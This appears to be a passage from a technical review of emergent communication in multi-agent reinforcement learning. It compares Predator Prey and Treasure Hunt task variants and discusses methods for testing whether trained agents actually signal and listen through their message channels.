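The prey learned to keep silent under all three rewards. This took longest in the cooperative setting, where the prey sent messages at first. All the agents shared one network, which had to learn to keep the gate open for the predators and shut for the prey. When Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a StarCraft search task, the enemy unit also learned to keep silent.

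Makaske examined whether predators with better sight send messages less often. On a 10×10 grid with the mixed reward, predators with vision 0 opened their gates 84% of the time by the end of training, while those with vision 2, which see up to 25 cells, did so 52% of the time. Makaske suggests that predators with better sight notice the prey earlier and so can stop sending earlier. This is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance, because the comparison rests on one run for each level of vision, in the setting where the reward gives predators the least incentive to control their gates.

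Sight had a much clearer effect on performance. With vision 2, the predators always succeeded and took 13.0 steps on average. With vision 0, they succeeded in 23% of episodes and took 36.5 steps on average, although they were still improving when training ended. Both teams had a communication channel, but messages did not make up for the missing sight within the training time. Predators that see only their own cells have less to report and take longer to discover which messages are useful.

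### The same success with fewer messages

IC3Net's gate closes only if silence helps an agent earn its reward, so a cooperative team has no reason to send fewer messages. Vijay and colleagues wanted agents that send only what the task needs, as robots with limited power or bandwidth would have to. The training objective of their system, ECNet, includes a small penalty for every message.

A penalty can easily stop communication. Early in training the messages are still useless, so agents can close their gates to reduce the penalty without doing worse at the task. They then never learn to send anything useful. Vijay and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty in only half of the training episodes and telling the agents which kind of episode they are in. In the other half, the agents can keep their gates open and develop a protocol. ECNet also repeats the last message an agent received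 whenever no new one arrives.

Their Predator Prey task puts ten predators and a stationary prey on a 20×20 grid for up to 80 steps. Each predator sees only the four cells next to its own and earns 1 for every step it spends on the prey. An episode succeeds only if all ten are on the prey at the same time. The table shows some of the results. Message counts are per agent, and a message to nine teammates counts as nine.

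| System | Success (%) | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 14 | 0 |
| CommNet | 79 | 711 |
| TarMAC | 81 | 711 |
| TarMAC with ECNet, low penalty | 83 | 182 |
| CommNet with ECNet, high penalty | 59 | 25 |

The argument about unseen cells applies here too. A predator that sees its own cell and the four around it can cover at most 5 + 3 × 80 = 245 of the 400 cells, so no silent team could succeed in more than about 61% of episodes. TarMAC's 81% is well above this limit. A badly trained silent baseline may explain part of the gap between 14% and 81%, but not all of it.

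The benefit of communication looks larger when measured by success rate than by reward. The silent team succeeded about a sixth as often as TarMAC but earned 43% of TarMAC's reward, because predators that find the prey alone are rewarded even if their teammates never arrive.

CommNet did almost as well as TarMAC, although it had failed on a grid of the same size in Singh and colleagues' mixed setting. The rewards may explain the difference. Vijay and colleagues describe a training procedure that adjusts each agent's moves according to that agent's own reward, which is also the change that helped in Singh and colleagues' comparison.

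With the low penalty, TarMAC's agents sent messages on about a quarter of the steps and succeeded as often as before, because the prey never moves and hearing its position again adds nothing. Even a few well-timed messages can help a lot in this task. With the strictest settings, agents sent three to six messages per episode, too few for each agent to message the whole team once. These teams still succeeded in 31% to 37% of episodes, although the results varied widely between runs.

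The low message count does not prove that the agents learned when to send. In another task, where two agents each knew only the other's destination, Vijay and colleagues tested gates that opened at random. Teams took 22.2 steps per episode with random gates that were open 30% of the time, 16.4 with learned gates that were open about as often, and 14.8 when they always sent messages. The learned gates clearly opened at better moments in that task. Vijay and colleagues report no such comparison for Predator Prey, where random messages might do fairly well because the prey stays in place, so a sighting remains accurate for the rest of the episode.

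### Other tasks with the same name

Several quite different tasks are also called Predator Prey, and a result from one may not hold for another. The tasks differ mainly in what the predators cannot see.

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which capturing a prey takes at least two predators. Four predators hunt four moving prey on a 7×7 grid. The team gains 10 for each capture and loses 0.5 for each attempt by a single predator and 0.1 for each step. The predators have vision 2, so each sees about 17 of the 49 cells on average and often has one of the four prey in view. The difficult part is knowing whether a teammate is close enough to join the attack.

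Li and colleagues removed this information by making the predators invisible to each other. They also trained two teams that could not exchange messages. The one whose members could see nearby teammates did best of all, the one whose members could not did worst, and every team that exchanged messages fell between them. Messages therefore replaced part of what the predators would have learned by looking. The requirement for two predators did not by itself make messages necessary, since the most successful team sent none.

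The messages in this task can be simple enough for a person to use. Li and colleagues trained predators with only 16 possible messages and then mapped which observations went with which message. Similar observations mostly led to the same message. A person then used this map to choose the messages for one of the four predators. The team did slightly worse than with the trained network's messages for that predator, but better than with random ones. The human result comes from only 20 episodes, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

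Coordination is harder in Lo and Sengupta's version, where predators that cannot see each other have to block every direction a prey could move. In open space, this takes all four predators, so they have to choose the same one of the two prey. The prey moves with a probability of 70% at each step, so a sighting may be out of date by the time a teammate reads it, whereas in Singh and colleagues' task it stays valid for a whole episode.

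Prey can also be so common that finding one is easy. In a pursuit task maintained by the Farama Foundation, which publishes standard reinforcement learning environments, eight pursuers have to surround 30 randomly moving targets on a 16×16 grid. Each pursuer sees a 7×7 square, which would contain five or six targets on average at the start. Reporting a target would be of little use to a teammate that already sees several. The pursuers mainly need to agree on which target to surround, and those close to each other can often work this out from what they see.

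The name "mixed" also refers to different rules in different versions. In POSGGym's *Predator Prey*, another grid version, the "mixed" setting rewards only the predators that took part in a capture. In Singh and colleagues' mixed setting, each predator has to reach the prey itself, and no capture requires a partner. Predators therefore have a reason to call teammates in POSGGym's version, where a capture may require help, but not under Singh and colleagues' mixed reward.

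Versions of the task also differ in which agents can communicate with each other. In the predator prey task used in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), an agent can request information only from teammates within its field of view. This restriction saves messages when agents mainly need to coordinate with those nearby. On Singh and colleagues' grids, it would remove most of the benefit of communication, because a predator with vision 1 could ask only teammates in neighbouring cells, and the teammate that has found the prey is usually much farther away.

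In the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, three slow pursuers try to hit one faster agent among obstacles in continuous space. Each collision adds 10 to the pursuers' reward and subtracts 10 from the prey's. Very little is hidden from the pursuers, because each agent observes the relative positions of all the others, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*. They have to work together to cut off the prey's escape, but they can work out how to do this during training. Pynadath and Tambe's result for agents that see the whole state suggests that messages could add little or nothing to the best possible team's performance here. If a communication channel improves a trained team's score, it most likely does so by making training easier.

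## Treasure Hunt: when one agent knows and another must act

In the grid version of Predator Prey, any predator may find the prey first, and every predator can walk to it. In the original Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find a treasure but never reach it, while another can reach it but would need a long search to find it. Several quite different tasks now share this name or a similar one, and in some of them no agent has private information.

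### A finder below and a collector above

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) introduced Treasure Hunt as a test for agents that train separately, with no gradients passing through the communication channel. The map is a grid 18 cells high and 24 wide, with one horizontal corridor near the top and another near the bottom. Four vertical tunnels lead down from the top corridor, and a single row of wall separates them from the bottom one. The treasure lies at the lower end of one tunnel. The collector starts in the top corridor and can enter the tunnels, while the finder is confined to the bottom corridor.

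Each agent sees a 5×5 square centred on itself, or two cells in every direction, even through walls. As the finder walks along the bottom corridor, it sees the ends of the tunnels above it. The collector has to walk almost to the end of a tunnel before it can tell whether the treasure is there. It can't see from one tunnel into the next because the tunnels are at least three columns apart.

At every step, each agent also sends one of five symbols, which the other receives on the next step. When the collector reaches the treasure, both agents receive a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears at the end of a random tunnel. The score is the number of treasures the team collects in a 500-step episode. The tunnels change position every episode so that the agents cannot memorize the map.

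### The ceiling for silent teams

Searching the map takes many moves. Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, rebuilt the task and reported a tunnel length of 14 cells, counting from the top corridor. The treasure is therefore 13 moves below the corridor and comes into view after 11. A collector that enters the wrong tunnel wastes 22 moves, 11 down and 11 back.

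These distances give a rough estimate of how much messages help. If each new treasure is equally likely to appear in any of the four tunnels, one in four appears in the tunnel the collector has just emptied. For the other three, a collector that knows the right tunnel climbs 13 cells, walks an average of about 9 along the corridor and descends 13, which takes 35 moves. A collector that doesn't know enters one wrong tunnel on average before the right one, and needs about 61 moves. Averaged over all four cases, a treasure takes about 27 moves with the information and 46 without it, which allows about 19 treasures per episode compared with 11. The figure of 19 is slightly high because the finder needs time to locate each new treasure, although it can do much of this while the collector is climbing.

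Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs without a channel to measure how well silent pairs can do, and the best pair reached a final score of 13. They count a pair with a channel as communicating usefully only if it scores more than that. The score is somewhat higher than the calculated estimate of 11, which may be partly luck, as it was the best of 50 runs. The collector might also learn a little from the finder's position without a channel. The finder sees the treasure from two rows below, so a collector standing on the treasure can see part of the finder's corridor. A score of 13 is only the best that training found, but the estimate suggests that a silent team could not score much higher just by searching well.

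The 50 pairs averaged 15.1 when they had a channel and two extra training objectives, which encourage the finder to vary its symbols and the collector to react to them. Nearly all of these pairs scored above 13, while most pairs trained without the objectives did not. Even the successful pairs often settled on a partial code. Eccles and colleagues found that in some pairs the finder reported on only one tunnel and left the collector to search the others. This still helps, because the collector saves 22 moves for every wrong tunnel it avoids.

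Bhatt and Buro got higher scores with the same extra objectives, up to an average of 16.45 over 12 runs. They kept 13 as the threshold but did not train silent pairs. Their agents also had an objective that improves memory, which a silent collector needs to avoid searching the same tunnel twice. Silent pairs trained in the same way might therefore have scored higher than those of Eccles and colleagues, so part of the difference between 16.45 and 13 may not be due to messages.

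The channel is large enough for this task. A message is one of five symbols, so it can carry about 2.3 bits. Naming one of four tunnels takes only 2 bits, and the fifth symbol can mean that the finder is still looking. This works if both agents number the tunnels the same way. The finder sees only five columns at a time, so it would have to count the tunnels as it passes them. It could report the column instead, which would take about 4.5 bits, or two symbols in a row. A trip to the treasure usually takes dozens of moves, so there is plenty of time for either.

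### Two agents with hidden goals

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, tested two tasks that later work has linked to Treasure Hunt. In the first, a search task, two agents on a 10×10 grid must each reach their own goal cell. An agent sees either goal only when it is on or right next to that goal's cell. The agents share a reward, which rises when either gets closer to its goal and falls for every step that a goal remains unreached. Each agent can send 40 bits per step.

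This task is closer to Predator Prey than to the tunnels. Neither agent starts with information about the goals, and either may find its partner's goal while looking for its own. A silent agent can still find its goal by searching the whole grid. Two agents that search different halves and report what they find would need roughly half as long to locate each goal.

The useful message can be very short. Naming one of 100 cells takes about 6.6 bits, but the agents in this task also receive each other's position. If an agent signals as it passes its partner's goal, the partner can see where the sender is, so a single bit nearly identifies the goal's location. Silence also rules out the cells the other agent has visited.

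Agents in these experiments sent ten numbers, each rounded to one of 16 levels. Rounding normally stops gradients from passing through a channel. Freed and colleagues avoid this by giving both agents the same sequence of small random offsets. The sender adds an offset to its number before rounding, and the receiver subtracts it afterwards. The remaining error doesn't depend on the original number, so training can treat the channel as carrying real numbers with a little random noise.

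On a clean channel, teams trained this way did better in the search task than teams without a channel, though Freed and colleagues give the results only as learning curves. Agents that learned their messages by trial and error, as in RIAL, largely failed. Teams that could send unrounded numbers did best. They escaped a mediocre strategy in which the teams with messages rounded to 16 levels got stuck, possibly because the rounding was too coarse.

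The other task by Freed and colleagues separates knowledge from the ability to act on it much more strictly. Each agent sees its own position and its partner's goal, but not its own goal or its partner's position. The agents have no memory, so each message has to contain everything the receiver needs at that moment. A sender can't tell its partner to go left because it doesn't know where the partner is, so it has to name the goal cell, which takes the full 6.6 bits.

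A silent agent can still follow a fixed circuit through all 100 cells, which requires no memory because the next move depends only on the current cell. It would pass its goal after about 50 moves on average, whereas the direct route takes about 7.

Freed and colleagues used this task to find out how small the messages could be. With 20 bits or more, teams did about as well as teams sending unrounded numbers. With 10 or 5 bits they did slightly worse, and with 2 bits much worse. The small drop at 5 bits is surprising, since 5 bits can distinguish only 32 of the 100 cells. This is probably because an agent directed to the right small area soon comes across its goal.

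### Five treasures and a doubtful speed

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a Treasure Hunt with five agents in a continuous 1×1 field. Each agent knows the coordinates of its own treasure, which the others cannot see. It can't collect this treasure itself, so it has to guide the others to it with learned messages. The score is the number of steps the team takes to finish, so lower is better.

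Yu and colleagues credit the task to Freed and colleagues, but its rules differ from those of the search task, where agents have to discover the goals. They are closer to the rules of the task with hidden goals, because in both tasks an agent knows from the start where another agent has to go. Each agent is the finder of one treasure and a possible collector of the others. If several teammates can collect the same treasure, they also have to agree on who goes where, which a pair of agents doesn't have to do. It is unclear from the published rules whether each treasure has a designated collector.

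The stated speed of 0.9 can hardly be right. An agent that fast would cross the whole field in little more than one step and overshoot most treasures. In Food Collector, a task in the same work with a field of the same size, agents move at 0.15. The 0.9 is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.09, but the appendix doesn't mention the speed again.

How much information an agent must send depends on how close a collector has to get to a treasure, which the rules also don't specify. If the collector only had to reach the right one of 25 equal squares, 4.6 bits would be enough, and 100 squares would take 6.6 bits. The messages in this task are vectors of real numbers, so their size is unlikely to be the limit.

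Without messages, a team could only sweep the field until it ran into treasures it cannot see. Yu and colleagues measure how much each task depends on messages by how far random noise in them slows down a TarMAC team. The slowdown is larger in Treasure Hunt than in Food Collector or Predator Prey. This fits the rules, since agents in the other two tasks can see a target once they are near it. However, the measure only shows how much trained agents rely on their messages. Yu and colleagues did not train a team without messages, and such a team might have managed fairly well even in a task where trained agents rely on them heavily.

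### Treasure tasks without private information

Other treasure tasks are difficult for reasons that have little to do with messages. *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ba, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one called Find the Treasure, in which four agents have 50 steps to find a treasure in one of six red boxes. Two agents have to open a box together, which gives the team a penalty of 2, and finding the treasure gives a reward of 15. A team that keeps trying opens 3.5 boxes on average, for a total penalty of 7, so the expected total reward is positive, but agents that have just started training mostly receive the penalties.

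No agent knows which box holds the treasure until a pair opens it. Messages can help two agents meet at the same box, but they can't reveal which box is the right one. In tests by Ba and colleagues, agents that exchanged messages using the GA-Comm system failed completely, while agents that learned independently without a channel did relatively well. GA-Comm also used a different learning algorithm from the independent agents, so this result doesn't prove that messages were useless.

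In FindTreasure, from *Hierarchical Task Network Planning for Facilitating Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one agent must stand at a lever so that the other can enter the room with the treasure. Each agent observes both agents' positions, so neither needs to tell the other anything. The difficulty is discovering during training that standing at the lever leads to the treasure, and not settling for a trap that ends the episode with a reward of 3 instead of 100.

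In Cooperative Treasure Collection, six hunters collect treasures and two "banks" store them, but every agent can see everything. In *A Decentralized Communication Framework based on Dual-Level Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a messaging system called 2ReCom still beat MADDPG, a standard method without messages. Since nothing is hidden from any agent, the gain must come from better training.

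### What fixed roles isolate and what they leave out

The four designs with private information compare as follows. The entries for silent teams and bits are calculated from the rules.

| Task | Who knows | Who can act | What a silent team can do | Bits needed | How the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels (Eccles and colleagues) | The finder, after looking | The collector | Search the tunnels one by one | 2 | Enter the tunnel, at a cost of 22 moves if the message is false |
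| Search (Freed and colleagues) | Whichever agent passes a goal | The agent that owns the goal | Sweep the grid | 1 if sent on the spot, otherwise up to 6.6 | Walk to a cell next to the reported goal |
| Hidden goals (Freed and colleagues) | The partner, from the start | The agent that owns the goal | Follow a circuit through every cell | 6.6 | Not by looking, since it never sees its own goal |
| Five treasures (Yu and colleagues) | The treasure's owner, from the start | The owner's teammates | Sweep the field blindly | 6.6 for 100 squares | Only by going there |

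Fixed roles, as in the tunnels, make it easier to tell what messages contribute. Nearly everything the collector learns about a distant treasure has to come from the finder, so researchers can compare the finder's symbols with the treasure's location, and the collector's movements with those symbols. In Predator Prey, a predator that heads for the prey may have received a message or seen the prey itself, so a better score can come from better searching as well as better messages.

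Fixed roles also make the best and worst reasonable scores easier to calculate. In the navigation task of Kajić and colleagues, the sender sees the goal and only the receiver moves. Without useful messages, the receiver can do no better than visit every possible location. The upper limit is the score of an agent that knows the goal and takes the shortest route, and the trained pairs came close to it. For a symmetric search, the best score with communication depends on how well several agents can divide up the grid, which is much harder to calculate.

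Vijay and colleagues used an even simpler task with fixed roles, called Secret. Five agents each choose one of 20 actions at every step. Only one action earns a reward, and one agent knows which. The best protocol is obvious in advance, because the agent with the secret needs to send only one message of about 4.3 bits and the others can stay silent. They could therefore compare the number of messages their agents sent with the smallest number possible, which they could not do in their Predator Prey task.

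The same simplicity leaves out much of what makes communication difficult in a larger team. The collector receives messages from only one agent, so it never has to weigh conflicting reports or pick out one useful message from nine, and TarMAC's attention would have nothing to select. The finder doesn't need to learn when to send, because sending symbols carries no penalty and it can repeat the same one until the collector arrives. Each agent also has the same role in every episode, so one network only has to learn to send useful symbols and the other to interpret them. A predator has to do both, and whether it has anything useful to send changes as it searches.

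The version with five treasures brings back some of these difficulties. Each agent sends its own messages while receiving messages from four others about different treasures, and must decide which to follow. But every agent knows from the first step what it has to report, so none needs to search for information or judge whether a discovery is worth reporting.

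## How to tell whether agents really use the channel

In Treasure Hunt, the finder has something worth reporting and a channel for reporting it, but training often fails to produce a useful report. A team with a channel may also score well for reasons unrelated to its messages. Researchers therefore check separately whether the sender's messages depend on what it knows and whether the receiver's actions depend on those messages.

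### Why a channel can stay unused

The difficulty with RIAL in the one-bit game also arises in Treasure Hunt, and Eccles and colleagues call it a joint exploration problem. While the finder sends random symbols, the collector should ignore them. The finder then earns the same reward whatever it sends, so neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

It might seem that a finder only has to favour the right symbol slightly for the collector to start learning from it. Eccles and colleagues point out that this fails in some tasks. Suppose the treasure is in the left tunnel 60% of the time and in the right one 40% of the time, and the collector can enter only one. Without messages, it should always go left. If the finder names the correct tunnel with probability *q*, then after the message "right" the treasure is in the right tunnel with probability

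0.4*q* / (0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*))

This is above one half only if *q* is above 0.6. A finder that improves from 50% to 59% accuracy therefore gives the collector no reason to change its behaviour, so the finder gets no extra reward. Training methods often add a bonus for random behaviour to keep agents exploring, which makes the problem worse by pushing the finder's messages back towards chance.

Agents can also get stuck using only part of the channel. Bhatt and Buro studied a game with three states, in which only the sender sees the state and the receiver picks one of three actions. In many runs with a standard learning method, the sender used the same message for two of the states, and the receiver responded with an action that was best in one and almost as good in the other. Bhatt and Buro suspect a vicious cycle in which the sender gains too little from separating the two states while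 the receiver treats them alike, and the receiver can't treat them differently until the sender separates them.

### Measuring signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines signalling and listening separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. An agent shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than a vector of zeros would. Almost any trained agent meets these definitions to some degree, so the important measure is how much it signals or listens.

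Eccles and colleagues measure signalling by the mutual information between a message *m* and the sender's history *x*, which includes everything the sender has observed, done and received so far:

I(*m*; *x*) = H(*m*) − H(*m* | *x*)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the message without knowing the sender's history, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the whole history is known. If the finder uses a different symbol for each of four equally likely tunnels, the first term is 2 bits and the second is 0, so the messages carry 2 bits. The mutual information is zero if the finder always sends the same symbol, because both terms are 0, and also if it picks one of four symbols at random, because both terms are 2 bits.

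For listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). In a single situation, where the receiver has observation *o*, it is

CIC = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*m*) · *π*(*a* | *o*, *m*) · log [*π*(*a* | *o*, *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*m*) is the probability that the sender sends message *m*, *π*(*a* | *o*, *m*) is the probability that the receiver then takes action *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of that action across all messages. To calculate CIC, a researcher gives the receiver every possible message in the same situation, records the action probabilities after each, and averages the result over many situations. A collector that turns left after one of two equally likely messages and right after the other has a CIC of 1 bit, while a collector that turns left after both has a CIC of 0.

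A test of whether agents use the channel should vary the message while keeping the situation fixed. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, counts which actions follow which messages over many games. Lowe and colleagues describe a case where this fails. One agent always announces its next move truthfully, and the other picks the best reply, which depends on payoffs that change at random every round. The second agent relies heavily on the announcements, but over many rounds each of its actions follows each announcement equally often, so the older measure is zero.

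This version of CIC covers only the receiver's next action. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, reports that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. That works for games with one move, but a collector with memory may store a symbol and act on it many steps later. Eccles and colleagues therefore compare the receiver's full history *x<sub>t</sub>* with the same history *x′<sub>t</sub>* after removing every message:

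CIC(*x<sub>t</sub>*) = H(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *x′<sub>t</sub>*) − H(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *x<sub>t</sub>*)

The measure is how much all the messages so far reduce uncertainty about the receiver's next action *a<sub>t</sub>*. When Eccles and colleagues used it in training, they also tried removing only the latest message, but this did no better than their baseline. That is probably because a finder often repeats a symbol for many steps, so the latest copy adds little to what the collector already remembers.

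### Messages that nobody acts on

Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling can occur without any listening. Two agents played games in which each had two, four or eight possible actions, and a table gave each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see both tables. The agents took turns sending a message and then acted at the same time.

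The messages looked meaningful. In the smallest games, one agent seemed to announce its next action. Lowe and colleagues measured this by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. They then trained new agents whose messages never arrived, because a random message replaced each one on the way. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
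|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Agents whose messages never arrived earned about the same rewards as the others, for example 1.42 compared with 1.43 in the games with two actions.

The last two rows of the table show where the pattern comes from. One network normally produces both the action and the message. To choose good actions, the network has to separate situations that call for different actions in its inner layers. The message output uses the same layers, so its messages differ between those situations even if nobody has trained it. When separate networks produce the action and the message, the pattern almost disappears.

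CIC confirmed that messages had little effect on the receivers' actions. In the values that Lowe and colleagues report, the minimum score, which means a message had no effect, is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages instead of zero. For the games with two actions, the minimum was 1.386 and the average was 1.408, and 89% of games scored within 2% of the minimum. With eight actions, 99.9% of games did.

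The messages were also redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action and found that the predictions were about as good without the agent's message, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information needed. The game therefore lacks the kind of private information that makes Treasure Hunt depend on communication.

Even so, the warning applies to search tasks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the same false pattern can appear whenever messages and actions share layers, though they don't claim this is common. Messages and actions normally share layers in teams that play Predator Prey, so a predator's messages could closely match its movements even if no teammate reacted to them.

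### Training agents to signal and listen

The two extra objectives that Eccles and colleagues used in Treasure Hunt are based on the measures of signalling and listening. Each is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. The signalling loss is

*L*<sub>signal</sub> = −*λ* H(*m*) + (H(*m* | *x*) − H<sub>target</sub>)²

averaged over the sender's histories. The first term encourages the sender to use all its symbols about equally often. The second encourages it to be fairly consistent in any one situation, but not completely. Eccles and colleagues set the target at about half the maximum entropy, because maximising mutual information directly gave poor results. They suspect that the gradient becomes unmanageable as the sender's choices approach certainty.

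The listening loss is

*L*<sub>listen</sub> = −Σ<sub>*a*</sub> |*π*(*a* | *x*) − *π̄*(*a* | *x′*)|

where *π* gives the receiver's action probabilities with its messages, and *π̄* is a prediction of them without the messages. The same network makes this prediction with zeros in place of the messages, and a further loss trains it to be accurate. The listening loss falls as the two sets of probabilities move apart, which rewards the receiver for reacting to what it hears.

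Neither loss depends on the treasure. A finder could satisfy the first by reporting its own position, and a collector could satisfy the second by arbitrarily turning left after one symbol and right after another. The losses help because each makes one agent behave in a way the other can learn from. The collector can learn what the symbols mean if they already differ between situations, and the finder can learn which symbols bring rewards if the collector already reacts to them.

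Eccles and colleagues observed this in a simpler task, where a sender and a receiver each saw a handwritten digit and the receiver had to give the sum. Without messages, the receiver could be right only 10% of the time, and none of 50 pairs trained on reward alone did noticeably better. With the listening objective, 88% of pairs learned to communicate, compared with 98% with the signalling objective and 100% with both. The researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given the other's current behaviour. With the listening objective, the sender's possible gain rose first and the receiver's followed. With the signalling objective, the order was reversed.

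Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, an idea from earlier work, did not help any of the 50 pairs. Eccles and colleagues explain that the message that most influences a receiver need not be related to what the sender sees.

In Treasure Hunt, they again trained 50 pairs for each combination of objectives and counted those that scored above 13, the best result of any silent pair:

| Extra objective | Pairs above 13 | 95% confidence interval | Average score of all pairs |
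|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 18–42% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 84% | 71–92% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 64% | 50–76% | 13.94 |
| Both | 94% | 84–98% | 15.14 |

The pairs trained on reward alone that stayed at or below 13 averaged about 11.6, roughly what a collector can achieve by searching without help. Adding either objective made successful communication much more common. It is less certain that using both is better than using signalling alone, because the intervals overlap.

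Bhatt and Buro repeated the comparison with 12 pairs per method. Five pairs beat 13 without extra objectives. All 12 did with the signalling objective alone, so adding the listening objective could not raise the count. They also tested a sender that chooses the message from which a receiver could best infer what the sender knows. This method needs no change to the receiver, and 11 of 12 pairs beat 13 with it.

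When agents are trained to increase a measure of communication, a high value is weaker evidence that their messages are useful, because training may have raised the value without improving the messages. Eccles and colleagues therefore examined what two of their trained pairs of agents did with the channel.

### Reports on a single tunnel

One pair had the median score among those trained with both objectives. Its finder walked to the rightmost tunnel and reported for the rest of the episode whether the treasure was there. When it sent one symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. Another symbol carried almost no information, because the treasure was about equally likely to be in any of the four tunnels when the finder sent it.

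This protocol is a local optimum. It works better than silence, and small changes don't improve it. A perfect yes-or-no report on one of four equally likely tunnels carries about 0.8 bits, less than half the 2 bits needed to name the right tunnel. To report on a second tunnel, the finder would have to leave the first and send a symbol that the collector doesn't yet understand, so the pair would face the joint exploration problem again. In the pair with the highest score, the finder appeared to report on several tunnels, though no symbol identified a single tunnel more than 56% of the time.

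To test whether the collector acted on the finder's symbols, Eccles and colleagues overrode the channel after 100 steps. From then on, the collector received only the symbol most strongly linked to one tunnel, whatever the finder sent. They measured how long the collector took to reach a cell near the bottom of that tunnel, just out of sight of any treasure. In the median pair, the average time fell from 100.6 steps with normal messages to 36.1 with the fixed symbol. A direct walk from the end of another tunnel takes roughly 35 moves, so the collector must usually have made few detours. In the best pair, the average fell from 85.4 steps to 41.3.

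This is stronger evidence than the 75% correlation, which describes only the finder. Even a correlation between the symbol and the collector's visits would not prove that the collector was listening, because the treasure's location would explain both. The finder tends to send that symbol when the treasure is in the last tunnel, and a collector that ignores every message still visits that tunnel because it searches until it finds the treasure. With the fixed symbol, the collector receives the same message wherever the treasure is, so the location can't explain why it arrives sooner. Seeing the treasure can't explain it either, because the timing stops before the collector can see the end of the tunnel.

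The experiment covers only two pairs and one symbol in each. It shows that the symbol steers the collector, but the evidence that steering is useful comes from the scores.

### What the different tests can show

Researchers can interfere with a channel in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train another team without a channel | The channel improves the result of training | Which messages matter, and whether a better silent team exists |
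| Remove messages from a trained team | The team relies on receiving messages | Whether it uses their content |
| Fix the channel to one familiar symbol | That symbol changes what the receiver does | Whether other symbols do, and whether the team benefits |
| Shuffle real messages | The right message has to arrive in the right situation | How the team would do with no messages |
| Measure causal influence | Which messages change actions, and in which situations | Whether the changes are useful |

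Removing messages is the easiest test, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those in training. If an agent never received a vector of zeros in training, it may perform badly when zeros replace its messages because the input is unfamiliar, even if the real messages contained nothing useful. They recommend instead training one team with a channel and another without one from the start.

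Removing messages is a more convincing test when it is repeated with a second type of replacement. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced trained agents' messages with zeros in one test and random values in another. Performance dropped significantly in both, so the drop wasn't only a reaction to zeros.

Agents can learn to rely on messages they don't need, so a drop in success when messages are blocked does not prove that the task requires communication. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), two agents on a 6×6 grid succeeded less often when every message was replaced with 0. The agents normally used 0 as one of their symbols, so it was not an unfamiliar input. But in this version of the task, both agents could see the whole grid, and the best possible team needs no messages.

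*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its agents trained with messages inside a learned model of their environment, but in one set of runs they had to act without them. Reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on one simulated robot. On two versions of another robot, it either did not fall or fell by no more than the variation between runs. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that only training without messages would test whether a task needs them.

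Shuffling messages avoids giving agents unfamiliar inputs, because every message is a real one. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) tests agents that plan routes around each other by swapping their messages, so that the content no longer matches the sender. This works when it matters who sent a message. In Predator Prey, the test could miss real communication, because "the prey is in column 9, row 2" is just as useful from any teammate. The swap would barely change the input to a CommNet predator, which receives only the average of its teammates' messages. Researchers would have to use messages from another episode, in which the prey was somewhere else.

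Mutual information estimated from a limited sample is seldom exactly zero, even when messages have no influence, because some coincidences always occur. In Lowe and colleagues' games, random messages had a speaker consistency of 0.001 with two actions and 0.016 with eight. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studies language models that send each other numbers while playing simple games. To account for coincidences, it reassigns whole sequences of messages between runs and counts the measured dependence only if it is larger than the reassigned messages would produce by chance. The receivers' choices did depend on the messages, but the paper stresses that this doesn't prove the models shared a code with definite meanings.

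*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) applies the two criteria to Predator Prey itself, and reports both signalling and listening among agents whose messages can get lost on a simulated wireless channel. The agents also adjusted how often they sent messages depending on the state of the channel. That adjustment, like the opening of IC3Net's gates, is evidence about senders only, so listening needs separate evidence.

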